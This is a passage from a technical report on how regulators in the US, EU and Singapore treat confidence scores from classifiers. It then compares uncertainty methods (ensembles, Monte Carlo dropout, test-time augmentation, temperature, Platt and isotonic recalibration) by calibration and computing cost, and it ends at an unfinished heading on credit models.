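The FDA is stricter about how companies run the test. They should finish the study plan before testing and should not adjust the model in light of the results. A company that sees a poor calibration plot can't correct the scores on the same test data and present the improved plot as its result. The test data should generally come from different hospitals or clinics than the training data, and the FDA suggests that at least three sites in different parts of the United States may be appropriate. It also warns that software that discards "low-quality" images can make a device look more accurate than it is.

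The FDA asks for results by sex, age, race, ethnicity, clinical site and equipment, among other factors, but a subgroup has to be large enough for statistical proof only if the company makes a specific claim about it. A device could therefore reach the market with good evidence of overall calibration but data from only a handful of patients in some age groups. A hospital with many patients in those groups should ask for the subgroup figures.

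Companies should also describe the uncertainty in the diagnoses they use as the correct answers, including how much clinicians disagree. This would show whether a dataset records only the majority opinion.

The device's label should explain what the output means and how the device performs at each operating point. If hospitals can change the alert threshold, the application should describe who may do so and how. As with the Epic Sepsis Model, a hospital still has to check the threshold on its own patients.

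### American banks and SR 26-2

American bank regulators treat a credit or fraud classifier as a source of model risk, the danger of losing money through decisions based on a model's output. Their main text from 2011 was a letter called SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) replaced it with new guidance, which the Federal Reserve issued as SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The OCC's bulletin on the new text, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also withdrew the agency's 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models. Web pages and software brochures that still present SR 11-7 as a current requirement are out of date.

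The agencies expect SR 26-2 to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers complex quantitative models, including AI, so it applies to a classifier that estimates an applicant's default risk from income and debts. It excludes fixed rules that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them, such as rejecting everyone below a certain income. It also excludes generative AI and AI agents, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving". If a bank uses a chatbot to rate applicants, the agencies still expect its general risk management to decide what controls the chatbot needs. The OCC says the agencies will soon ask for information on how banks use AI, including generative AI and AI agents.

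Outcomes analysis is the part of SR 26-2 closest to a calibration check. A bank compares a model's outputs with what happened, for example by back-testing (running the model on past cases whose outcomes are known). The Federal Reserve and the other agencies write that if the results keep falling outside the bank's own performance thresholds, the bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model. The agencies don't specify a calibration measure or set a threshold.

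A bank could therefore measure the wrong thing. Suppose its model predicts that 2% of borrowers will default and 5% do, as in the earlier loan example. If the bank tracks only the AUROC, it could call this outcomes analysis and still miss the error. The agencies say, however, that the analysis should assess performance against the model's objectives and business use. For a model that sets interest rates, a bank can hardly do this without checking whether predicted default rates match actual ones.

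SR 26-2 has little legal force. The agencies state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". A footnote preserves their power to act against violations of law and against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. An examiner therefore could not criticize a bank merely for never having drawn a calibration plot, but could presumably act if the bank's provisions were dangerously small because its estimated default probabilities were much too low.

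SR 11-7 described all models as uncertain and inaccurate to some degree, and gave the confidence interval around an estimate as one way to measure this. The new text has no similar passage, but banks may still follow the older advice.

The agencies apply the same principles to models that a bank buys. The supplier may keep the code and training data secret, but the bank can still compare the model's scores with the outcomes of its own borrowers. To do this, it needs a purchase contract that lets it keep the scores and a record of which model version produced each one.

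### European capital rules

Under the European Union's Capital Requirements Regulation, a bank needs its supervisor's permission to use its own estimates of borrowers' default probabilities to calculate how much capital it must hold. It must then sort borrowers into grades and estimate each grade's default probability from the long-run average of yearly default rates. Article 185 requires the bank to regularly compare the actual default rate in each grade with its estimate and to analyse any result outside the expected range. If actual default rates stay above the expected values, the bank must raise its estimates. Under the regulation, the bank itself defines how large a deviation calls an estimate into question.

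Supervisors care about the level of the probabilities because the capital requirement depends on it. Under the regulation, banks enter each probability into a formula meant to cover losses in all but the worst year in a thousand. Suppose the earlier portfolio of 1,000 loans of 10,000 each, with a loss of 60% on default, consists of ordinary consumer loans. The formula then requires about 620,000 in capital at a default probability of 2%, and about 710,000 at 5%. A bank that used 2% when the true figure was 5% would hold about 90,000 too little capital.

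The probabilities in this formula are meant to be long-run averages, not the best forecasts for the coming year. Suppose the yearly default rates in one grade over five years are 1%, 1%, 2%, 4% and 2%. The estimate is their average, 2%, and it is correct as an average even though twice that share of borrowers defaulted in the fourth year.

Article 179 also requires banks to add a margin of conservatism for estimation error, which must be larger when the data or methods are less satisfactory. A bank with few past defaults might therefore have to use 2.3% instead of 2%. The law also sets a minimum of 0.05% for most loans to companies and consumers, so a bank whose best-grade borrowers default at a rate of 0.02% still has to use 0.05%.

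IFRS 9, the international accounting standard that listed European companies use for loans, instead requires provisions to reflect an unbiased, probability-weighted estimate of losses under current and expected conditions. A bank may therefore have two default probabilities for the same borrower, a cautious long-run figure for capital and an unbiased current one for provisions. Developers need to know which figure a classifier should produce before they judge its calibration, because a model that is right for one purpose will usually look miscalibrated for the other.

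The European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area, explains how it applies the capital rules in its guide to internal models. The July 2025 edition added a section on machine learning. The ECB expects a bank to be able to explain the results of a machine learning model and to show that better performance justifies the model's complexity. The ECB relies on the guide when deciding whether a bank may use a model, although the guide isn't law.

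These duties do not cover fraud classifiers, or credit models at banks that calculate their capital with the standard percentages set by law.

### Singapore's guidelines

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued guidelines on AI risk on 7 October 2026. Tan (2026), in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*, reports that they apply to every financial institution and all forms of AI, so they include the generative models and agents that the American agencies left out. MAS plans to consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance it needs for agents.

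According to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026), the main expectations are that institutions assign clear accountability for oversight, manage risks throughout an AI system's life, control AI bought from others, and match their effort to the risk. None of these sets a standard for how accurate a stated probability must be. Institutions have until October 2027 to meet the expectations on oversight and risk-management systems, and until October 2028 to meet those on life-cycle controls, which include model testing, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*.

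MAS guidelines do not carry fines, but MAS can take a firm's compliance into account when it assesses the firm's overall risk. In March 2026, MAS published a handbook with case studies that banks can use, which Digital Policy Alert says a consortium of 24 financial firms helped to write.

### Which classifiers the EU AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes its main duties on "high-risk" systems. A system's purpose determines whether it is high-risk, regardless of its accuracy or complexity. An amendment, Regulation 2026/1744, postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act itself, such as credit scoring. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, it postponed them from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

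| Classifier | High-risk under the AI Act? | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Credit scoring of individuals | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Credit scoring of companies | Not under the credit category | – |
| Detection of financial fraud | No, the Act exempts it | – |
| Triage of emergency patients | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Diagnostic software that needs outside assessment | Yes | 2 August 2028 |
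| Camera that sorts castings | Usually not | – |
| Camera that stops a press when a hand is near | Machinery law applies instead | To follow by delegated act |

European device law requires an independent body to assess most software that informs diagnosis or treatment, and the AI Act classifies AI in devices that need this assessment as high-risk.

The Act usually does not cover factory inspection systems. It covers AI that serves as a safety component of certain products, and a camera that checks castings for cracks is not part of the casting. This holds even if the casting will become part of a car's brakes and a missed crack could kill someone. General product safety and liability laws still apply to the brake, but they do not specify how the manufacturer should calculate a classifier's confidence.

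A camera that stops a press to protect a worker's hand performs a safety function. Regulation 2026/1744 moved AI in machinery out of the AI Act's direct requirements and into the EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027. The European Commission will add the AI requirements later in a delegated act, a detailed rule it issues under powers granted by the law. Until then, makers of such cameras must meet the general safety requirements for machinery, but nothing equivalent to the AI Act's articles on accuracy and human oversight applies to them.

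### What the AI Act requires of a confidence score

Three articles of the AI Act affect confidence scores in high-risk systems, although none mentions calibration. Under Article 13, the provider (usually the developer) must make the system transparent enough for the organizations that use it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The system's instructions must give the expected level of accuracy, the known circumstances that could affect it and, where appropriate, the system's performance for specific groups of people.

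Article 14, on human oversight, requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, override or stop it, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer. A confidence score can help with all of this only if it is correct.

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy throughout the system's life, and the provider must declare that level and the measures used. The Act lets the provider choose the measures, so the provider of the inflated loan model from the first section could declare a perfect AUROC of 1 without disclosing that the model's probabilities were far too high.

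It is debatable whether this would be enough under Article 13. Suppose a credit system shows a loan officer a 90% chance of repayment for a group of applicants, but only 70% of them repay. The officer can't interpret that figure correctly, so a lawyer could argue that the provider has broken Article 13. The provider might reply that its instructions describe the score as a ranking and warn against reading it as a probability. That defence would be weak if the screen showed the score as a percentage. No court has decided the question, because these duties do not yet apply to credit systems. The Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover for breaches of providers' duties.

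The argument doesn't apply if the system shows no probability. A provider could display "refer to an officer" and hide the score. This would satisfy the wording more easily, but it would keep the officer from seeing whether a case is borderline or hopeless. A lender that wants its officers to see usable probabilities should require them in the contract, because the Act doesn't guarantee them.

Harmonised standards are supposed to turn these general duties into technical tests. In 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write them by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. The Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties partly because the standards were unfinished. In October 2025 a draft on quality management became the first to go out for public comment. The planned standard on accuracy and robustness matters more for classifiers, since it could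 specify calibration measures.

Regulators presume that a provider who follows a finished standard meets the duties it covers, but only once the Commission has published a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Providers may still prove compliance in another way. The presumption does not apply to a supplier who advertises compliance with a draft standard, so a buyer should ask which published reference the supplier relies on.

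### Is calibration a legal requirement?

Regulators do not generally require classifiers in healthcare, finance and manufacturing to give calibrated probabilities. The clearest exception is for European banks that use their own default probabilities to calculate capital. Even there, the duty applies to grades of borrowers over many years, includes a deliberate margin on the high side, and does not extend to the banks' other classifiers. IFRS 9 also requires banks to avoid bias in their estimates of credit losses, which they can't do for long if their default probabilities are consistently too low.

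The requirements for American medical devices are less certain. The FDA acknowledges that a statute or regulation can specify uncertainty studies for a particular type of device, and such a rule would be binding. Reviewers can also decide that they need a calibration analysis to judge whether a risk score is safe and effective. A manufacturer should therefore check the rules for its type of device and ask the FDA early, as the agency encourages.

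A hospital or factory can make limits on error, referrals and calibration legally binding, even where regulators have set none, by writing them into the purchase contract with the test that will decide whether the product meets them. The contract should also state who pays for recalibration when the patients or parts change. Without such terms, a supplier may deliver a poorly calibrated classifier and still comply with every rule in the table.

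| Sector | Text | Legal force | Uncertainty and calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare, US | FDA draft guidance, January 2025 | Draft, and not binding even when final | Information on output uncertainty; explanation of any calibration; calibration plots suggested for risk scores; no limit on the error |
| Healthcare, EU | AI Act, Articles 13–15 | Binding from 2 August 2028 for most diagnostic software | Output that users can interpret; declared accuracy; no mention of calibration |
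| Finance, US | SR 26-2, April 2026 | Not enforceable | Comparison of outputs with outcomes; the bank sets its own thresholds |
| Finance, EU | Capital Requirements Regulation | Binding on banks that use their own default probabilities for capital | Comparison of predicted and actual defaults in each grade; margin for estimation error; minimum probability of 0.05% for most loans |
| Finance, EU | ECB guide to internal models, July 2025 | Not law, but the ECB uses it when approving models | Explanation of machine-learning models and justification of their complexity |
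| Finance, EU | AI Act, Articles 13–15 | Binding from 2 December 2027 for credit scoring of individuals | Same as for healthcare |
| Finance, Singapore | MAS guidelines, October 2026 | Supervisory expectations, in stages from October 2027 | Management of AI risks throughout the life cycle; no calibration standard among the main expectations |
| Manufacturing, EU | Machinery Regulation | Binding from January 2027, with AI requirements to follow | No specific requirement for confidence scores yet; most inspection classifiers fall outside |
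| Manufacturing, international | ISO 14253-1 | Voluntary unless a contract includes it | 95% probability of conformity by default, for measured quantities only |

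## Methods that run the model many times, and what they cost

Regulators mostly leave the choice of method to the firm, so a developer can weigh what each method adds against the computing power it needs. The most demanding methods run a classifier several times on the same case and measure how much the results differ. This can help separate data uncertainty from model uncertainty, which a single probability can't do, but thirty passes take about thirty times as much computation as one.

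### Three ways to get different predictions

A deep ensemble is a group of networks, usually five to ten, that a developer trains separately on the same data. Each network starts from different random parameters and sees the examples in a different order, so each ends up with different parameters. The networks tend to agree on cases that resemble the training data but may disagree on other cases, because training didn't make them agree there. To classify a new case, the developer runs every network once and averages the probabilities. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell proposed the method in 2017. According to Thuy and Benoit (2024), in *Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles*, their experiments showed a clear gain with five networks and little further gain beyond ten.

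Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained network. Developers normally disable dropout after training, but here they leave it on, so each forward pass switches off a different random part of the network and gives slightly different probabilities. They run the same input perhaps 30 times and average the results.

Gal and Ghahramani introduced Monte Carlo dropout in 2016 to approximate Bayesian statistics, which averages predictions over all plausible parameter values instead of relying on one set. The full calculation is not feasible for large networks, so the dropout passes approximate it (Ruijs, Kosiakova and Javed, *Beyond Accuracy*, 2026). *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) notes that developers can add the method to a finished network just by leaving dropout on, but calls the approximation coarse. The results also depend on the dropout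 rate.

Test-time augmentation changes the input instead of the network. The software makes several versions of an image, for example by flipping or rotating it, classifies each version and averages the probabilities. In 2018, Ayhan and Berens used this to estimate uncertainty. Rotating an image of a casting doesn't change whether the casting is cracked, so large differences between the probabilities are a warning sign.

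The developer must choose changes that leave the right answer the same. *Trustworthy Visual Quality Inspection under Data Scarcity in Manufacturing* (Sapoutzoglou, Ribaira and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that inspects Philips electric shavers for defects, including misplaced print. Shifting the photograph sideways could hide or create that defect.

### Telling disagreement from shared doubt

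Suppose M members or passes give the probabilities p₁, …, p_M. The averaged prediction is

p̄ = (p₁ + … + p_M) / M.

Entropy measures how evenly a prediction spreads its probability over the classes:

H(p) = −Σₖ p(k) log₂ p(k),

where p(k) is the probability of class k. With two classes it ranges from 0 bits, when one class has 100%, to 1 bit, when each has 50%. Developers calculate three quantities from it:

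- total entropy, H(p̄), the entropy of the averaged prediction;
- average entropy, (H(p₁) + … + H(p_M)) / M, which they read as data uncertainty;
- mutual information, the total entropy minus the average entropy, which they read as model uncertainty.

The table applies these formulas to two castings that a five-member ensemble has examined.

| | Members disagree | Members equally unsure |
|---|---|---|
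| Defect probabilities | 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.58 from all five |
| Averaged prediction | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Total entropy | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Average entropy | 0.47 | 0.98 |
| Mutual information | 0.51 | 0 |

Under the thresholds from the earlier casting example, both parts go to an inspector, because 0.58 lies between 0.005 and 0.75. The mutual information helps the plant decide what to do after the inspection. For the first casting, it suggests that the training data were not sufficient to classify it reliably, so the plant should label more parts of that kind. For the second, better lighting or another photograph is more likely to help.

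Low mutual information shows only that the members agree. Five networks trained on glossy parts can all make the same mistake on a matt one. Besides an ensemble, Sapoutzoglou and colleagues tested a Bayesian network, which randomly changes some of its parameters at each pass. They used ten real photographs of fingerprints and ten of smudges, plus synthetic images, to train it to tell the two apart. Its reported model uncertainty on the 16 test images was zero. They warn that this probably reflects how they estimated it rather than a real absence.

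A small number of predictions also gives only a rough estimate of how much the predictions differ. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a study of networks that replace engineering simulations, puts the typical error in that estimate at about 35% for five ensemble members and 16% for 20 dropout passes. Halving the error takes roughly four times as many predictions.

### The time budget of a camera

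Suppose a camera photographs 30 parts a second, so the classifier has 33 milliseconds (ms) for each one, and a single pass takes 20 ms on a processor that draws 50 watts. The table shows the time and energy each method needs if the processor runs the passes one after another.

| Method | Delay per part | Parts per second | Energy per part | Networks to train and store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 20 ms | 50 | 1 joule | 1 |
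| Five-member ensemble | 100 ms | 10 | 5 joules | 5 |
| Six augmented images | 120 ms | 8.3 | 6 joules | 1 |
| 30 dropout passes | 600 ms | 1.7 | 30 joules | 1 |

Only the single pass keeps up with the camera. But delay (how long one part waits for its result) and throughput (how many parts the system handles per second) are separate problems. A delay of 600 ms is acceptable if a part takes a second to travel from the camera to the gate that removes bad parts. However, the processor finishes fewer than two parts a second, while 30 arrive. The plant could solve the throughput problem by installing 18 processors and giving each new part to the next free one, though the delay would still be 600 ms.

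If the gate is close enough that the result must arrive within 50 ms, the plant has to run each part's passes in parallel. Five processors, one for each ensemble member, cut the delay to about 20 ms. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* notes that running passes in parallel reduces neither the total computation nor the storage. At 30 parts a second, 30 dropout passes per part would still draw 900 watts, compared with 30 watts for one pass per part.

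A graphics processor (GPU) can also process several copies of an image at once. If one image leaves much of the GPU idle, a few more copies add little delay, but once the GPU is fully in use, every extra copy adds to the delay. Each copy also takes up working memory, so Maganti (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, ran 30 dropout passes in groups of five.

Small processors built into machines often handle one image at a time, which makes repeated passes especially slow. *Accelerated Execution of Bayesian Neural Networks using a Single Probabilistic Forward Pass* (2025) compares a Bayesian network that needs 30 passes with a version that calculates the spread in a single pass. On embedded ARM processors, the one-pass version was 13 to 112 times faster with 256 images at once, and 38 to 3,936 times faster with a single image. Cutting 30 passes to one explains only about a 30-fold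 speedup, so most of the largest gains must come from more efficient software.

Dropout and augmentation require training only one network, while a five-member ensemble requires training five, and the plant has to retrain all five whenever its parts change. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) reports training times of about 2.6 hours on a T4 GPU for a dropout network and about 10 hours on an A100, a much faster GPU, for ten ensemble members. Either training time is minor for networks this small, but if one network takes a week to train, five need five weeks of GPU time.

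A bank that decides on loan applications can ignore most of these limits. If its classifier takes 1 ms per applicant, 30 passes take 30 ms, which no applicant will notice. A hospital can also run 30 passes on each routine scan overnight. At 2 seconds per pass, 600 scans take ten hours on one GPU, so the work can finish before the radiologists arrive. But if the same system handles emergencies, an urgent scan that joins the end of the queue could wait for hours.

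### Measured speed and calibration

Few recent studies report both speed and calibration. The table shows two that do. It gives the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of cases with similar confidence. An ECE of 0.05 means an average gap of 5 percentage points.

| Study | Hardware | Method | Passes | Time per image | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
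| Sapoutzoglou and colleagues, shaver defects | Not stated | Ensemble | 5 | 0.06 s | 0.197 |
| | | Bayesian network | Not stated | 0.51 s | 0.245 |
| Maganti, retinal blood vessels | One GPU, type not stated | Single network | 1 | 0.08 s | 0.245 |
| | | Dropout | 30 | 2.65 s | 0.035 |
| | | Augmentation | 6 | 0.86 s | 0.035 |
| | | Ensemble | 5 | 3.90 s | 0.031 |

In the shaver study, the ensemble was about eight times faster than the Bayesian network. It took 63 ms, only 12% of the inspection time, because finding the shaver in the picture and searching for anomalies took much longer. A plant should therefore time its whole system before ruling out an ensemble as too slow. The calibration figures are weak evidence because they come from 24 test images. When Sapoutzoglou and colleagues trained the classifiers on 100 images per class instead of 500, the Bayesian network had the lower ECE.

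Maganti's system classifies every pixel of a retinal photograph as blood vessel or background. All three methods that use repeated runs (dropout, augmentation and the ensemble) were far better calibrated than the single network. But Maganti applied temperature scaling (dividing all scores by a constant) only to the dropout and augmentation results, so we can't tell whether this simple correction would have helped the single network as much. The ensemble's time of 3.90 seconds probably includes other work, such as loading the networks, because five passes at 0.08 seconds each should take only 0.4 seconds.

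Augmentation was faster than dropout and better at identifying the pixels that the system had got wrong. Maganti found that the chance of a wrong pixel having a higher uncertainty than a correct one was 88% with augmentation and 72% with dropout. *A Decision-Aware Evaluation Protocol for Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) compares the two methods on four medical datasets with equal numbers of passes (two, four or six). Augmentation detected errors better in all 24 comparisons, although its advantage shrank or occasionally reversed on one dataset when the researchers varied the dropout rate and the training run.

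Augmentation can also make predictions less accurate. When Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used it on heart scans in *SegWithU*, the overlap between the predicted and true outlines fell from 0.90 to 0.66 on a scale from 0 to 1. A developer should therefore compare accuracy with and without augmentation before using it to estimate uncertainty.

### Cheaper versions and what they lose

Most of a large network's computation takes place before its last layer, so a developer can run the earlier layers once and repeat only the last layer, using either dropout or several separately trained copies. If the last layer takes 0.1 ms of the camera's 20 ms, 30 repetitions bring the total to about 23 ms. But every repetition uses the same features, so if the earlier layers produce the same features for a glossy and a matt coating, no last layer can distinguish them.

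Jebeli, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested this kind of shortcut on more than 242,000 retinal photographs. They trained only the last layer of each network and kept the rest fixed, so their dropout passes and ensemble members differed only in that layer. The table gives the ECE for DINOv2, a general-purpose image network.

| Disease | One pass | 50 dropout passes | Five last layers | 20 augmented images |
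|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age-related macular degeneration | 0.257 | 0.264 | 0.270 | 0.183 |
| Diabetic retinopathy | 0.045 | 0.044 | 0.044 | 0.063 |
| Glaucoma | 0.171 | 0.175 | 0.164 | 0.059 |

Repeating the last layer hardly changed the calibration. Augmentation, which sends each altered image through the whole network, helped with two diseases and hurt with the third. Some of the large errors may come from the training, because Jebeli and colleagues gave extra weight to the rarer class. This tends to make that class's probabilities too high, and averaging many passes does not remove an error they all share. *A Decision-Aware Evaluation Protocol for Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation* also found that dropout in only the last part of the network was worse at detecting errors than dropout in several layers.

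Another approach is to let ensemble members share most of their parameters. In a batch ensemble, every member uses the same table of weights W for a layer but multiplies it by a small correction of its own:

Wᵢ = W ∘ (rᵢ sᵢᵀ).

Here rᵢ has one number for each input of the layer and sᵢ has one for each output. Each weight is multiplied by the number for its input and the number for its output. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, but each extra member adds only 2,000 numbers.

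Thuy and Benoit compared this with other ensembles on synthetic images of five industrial parts, using an RTX A5000 GPU. A snapshot ensemble saves copies of one network at different stages of its training. A multi-input network (MIMO) takes several images at once and gives a separate answer for each, so it acts as an ensemble when given copies of the same image. The table gives costs as multiples of a single network's cost.

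| Method | Accuracy | Cross-entropy | Training time | Running time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 97.7% | 0.105 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Deep ensemble, 8 members | 98.5% | 0.044 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Batch ensemble, 8 members | 98.7% | 0.050 | 1.85 | About 1.5 | About 1.1 |
| MIMO, 3 members | 96.6% | 0.106 | 1.5 | About 1.15 | About 1 |
| Snapshot ensemble, 8 members | 97.2% | 0.105 | 1 | 8 | 8 |

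The batch ensemble performed about as well as the deep ensemble in a fraction of the time. On the camera, it would take 1.5 times 20 ms, or 30 ms, which just fits the time limit. But Thuy and Benoit used a very small network on images of 32 by 32 pixels. A batch ensemble still sends eight copies of each image through the network, and a small network leaves most of a GPU free to process them together. A larger network that already fills the GPU would slow down much more. Zhou, Shelhamer and Pleiss (2025) note in *Asymmetric Duos* that ensembles with shared weights typically require training from scratch, so a developer who starts from a large pre-trained network usually can't use them.

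Distillation compresses an ensemble into one network. The developer trains the ensemble, then trains a single "student" network to reproduce the ensemble's averaged probabilities. The student needs only one pass, but the developer has to train both it and the ensemble. The student also loses the information about disagreement. It would learn to output 0.58 for both castings in the earlier example, even though the members disagreed about one of them. A student can also learn to predict the spread, but because it learns this from training examples, its predictions may be wrong for unfamiliar parts.

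A cascade runs extra passes only on doubtful cases. *Window-Based Early-Exit Cascades for Uncertainty Estimation* (2023) proposes running one ensemble member first and continuing with the others only when its uncertainty falls within a chosen window. The window can be set around the decision threshold, where more passes are most likely to change the decision. If the camera system needs the other four members for 10% of parts, the average time is 20 + 0.1 × 80 = 28 ms. This average is within the time limit, though each doubtful part still takes 100 ms.

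The average stays below 33 ms only while fewer than about 17% of parts are doubtful. If a new supplier's coating raises the share to 30%, the average rises to 44 ms and a queue forms. The plant would need a rule for this, such as sending the waiting parts to an inspector. A cascade also doesn't run the other members when the first is confident but wrong, and those are the errors an ensemble should help to catch.

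Zhou and colleagues suggest a two-member ensemble in which the second member, a "sidekick", is much smaller. They multiply each network's scores by its own constant, chosen on held-out data, and add the results. If the sidekick doesn't help, its constant can fall to zero. With a sidekick that added only 10% to 20% to the computation, the pair separated right answers from wrong ones better than the large network alone. The pair was hardly better calibrated, because temperature scaling had already corrected the large network. On the camera, a sidekick that adds 10% would bring the time to about 22 ms.

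### Ensemble, larger network or recalibration

A developer could instead use the compute for five passes to run one network five times as large. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) argue in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* that a larger network offers the same benefits as an ensemble. They found that disagreement among ensemble members added little to the quality of uncertainty estimates on unfamiliar data, and that a single network with similar accuracy did as well.

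*Window-Based Early-Exit Cascades for Uncertainty Estimation* compares the two options at equal computation instead of equal accuracy. It finds that ensembles are more efficient than larger networks at high computing budgets and bring more reliable gains on unfamiliar data. The two results are compatible, since a larger network may match an ensemble's uncertainty estimates but need more computation to do so. An ensemble is also easier to spread over several processors because its members run independently, whereas the layers of a large network must run in order.

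Zhou and colleagues report that ensembles gain less when a developer starts from a large pre-trained network, because networks that start from the same parameters tend to end up similar.

If the aim is calibration alone, correcting the scores of one network may be enough. QUMPHY, a European research project on the pulse signals that smartwatches record, tested several methods of detecting atrial fibrillation. QUMPHY's *Report on developing methods on uncertainty quantification* (2026) gives these ECE values for two networks:

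| Method | AlexNet | ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.122 | 0.098 |
| Dropout | 0.071 | 0.087 |
| Ensemble | 0.076 | 0.074 |
| Venn-ABERS recalibration | 0.055 | 0.055 |
| Dropout with isotonic recalibration | 0.048 | 0.055 |
| Ensemble with isotonic recalibration | 0.062 | 0.050 |

Venn-ABERS and isotonic recalibration both use a calibration set to adjust the scores to observed frequencies. QUMPHY appears to have applied Venn-ABERS to the single network, since the AUROC is the same. If so, one pass with corrected scores was better calibrated than uncorrected dropout or an uncorrected ensemble, and adding repeated passes to the correction improved calibration by at most 0.007. The test recordings came from only 24 people, so such small differences could easily be due to chance. The ensembles improved discrimination slightly, with AUROCs of 0.83 and 0.86 compared with 0.81 and 0.84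 for the single networks. Recalibration can't do this, because it hardly changes the order of the cases.

Fu and colleagues found a similar pattern on three sets of heart, brain and liver scans. A single network with temperature scaling had a lower average squared error than dropout on all three sets, and a lower error than a five-member ensemble on the brain scans. But the ensemble was better at ranking its predictions by reliability on all three sets, even though each member had trained on less data than the single network. This ranking matters most when a hospital wants to refer the least reliable cases to a specialist.

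Ensembles can also be poorly calibrated. In the crash-simulation study, which predicted physical quantities instead of classes, the ten-member ensemble was more accurate than dropout but understated its uncertainty by more than a factor of two. A developer who uses an ensemble should therefore check its averaged probabilities and recalibrate them if necessary. Recalibrating after averaging is better because the average of well-calibrated predictions can be underconfident.

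*Torch-Uncertainty* (Lafage, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source library that includes dropout, augmentation, temperature scaling, and deep, batch and snapshot ensembles. The plant with the camera could use it to compare these methods on its own parts and processors. It should start with a single recalibrated network, which adds almost nothing to the 20 ms. An ensemble would need at least three such processors to keep up, and is worth buying only if it lets the plant refer fewer parts to inspectors without shipping more defects.

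## Methods that need only one run

A plant that can't run a classifier several times on each input can still get more from one run than the raw softmax confidence. Recalibration corrects the probabilities of a finished classifier. Networks that measure distance or evidence produce a separate warning about unfamiliar inputs. Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a set of classes that contains the true one at a chosen rate.

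### Recalibration

Temperature scaling divides every raw score by the same positive number T, the temperature, before the softmax step:

qₖ = exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

In the smartwatch example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 gave probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Dividing the scores by a temperature of 2 gives 1, 0.5 and 0, which changes the probabilities to 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. The answer is still "hypertensive", because dividing all scores by the same positive number does not change which one is largest. Temperatures above 1 lower the confidence, and temperatures below 1 raise it, which suits an underconfident network.

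The developer chooses the temperature that gives the lowest cross-entropy on the calibration set. In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove that there is exactly one best value as long as the classifier makes at least one mistake on that set. If it makes none, a lower temperature always fits better, so the software pushes the confidence towards 100%. A classifier with a 3% error rate has a more than one in five chance of making no mistakes on a set of 50 cases. Mattei and Loureiro suggest forbidding temperatures below 1, so that the correction can never raise the confidence.

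Temperature scaling also works without the raw scores. Raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to one gives the same probabilities as dividing the raw scores by T. A hospital can therefore recalibrate a supplier's classifier itself if the software outputs a probability for every class.

Platt scaling is for two classes. If z is the raw score for "default", the corrected probability is

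q = 1 / (1 + exp(−(az + b))),

where the developer fits a and b on the calibration set. The number b shifts all the scores up or down, which temperature scaling can't do. With two classes, temperature scaling always leaves a probability of 50% at 50%, so it can't correct a model that overestimates everyone's risk of default. With a = 0.5 and b = −1, Platt scaling turns 50% (a score of 0) into 27%, and 88% (a score of 2) into 50%. The order of the applicants stays the same, but some of them move to the other side of a fixed cut-off.

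Matrix scaling extends this idea to many classes by letting each corrected score depend on all the raw scores. It can change the chosen class, and Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only correction of this linear kind that never does. Matrix scaling also has many more parameters to fit, 10,100 for 100 classes, and Guo and colleagues had 5,000 calibration images. On their 110-layer network, matrix scaling raised the ECE from 0.165 to 0.255, while temperature scaling cut it to 0.013.

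Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability. It finds the non-decreasing function g that minimizes

Σᵢ (yᵢ − g(sᵢ))²,

where sᵢ is the score of calibration case i, and yᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The algorithm sorts the cases by score and averages neighbours that are in the wrong order. Suppose five castings, from the lowest score to the highest, turn out to be sound, defective, sound, defective and defective. Their outcomes are 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1. The second and third are in the wrong order, so the algorithm averages them, and the corrected probabilities are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1.

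This method can correct errors of almost any shape, but it needs more data. With too little, it can estimate a defect probability of 100% from just two high-scoring castings that were defective. *Calibration Meets Reality* (Sinaga and Nair, 2025) gives an upper bound on the method's expected calibration error that shrinks with the cube root of the number of calibration cases, so halving the bound takes eight times as many cases. The paper recommends Platt scaling when there are fewer than 500.

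### Recalibrating credit models

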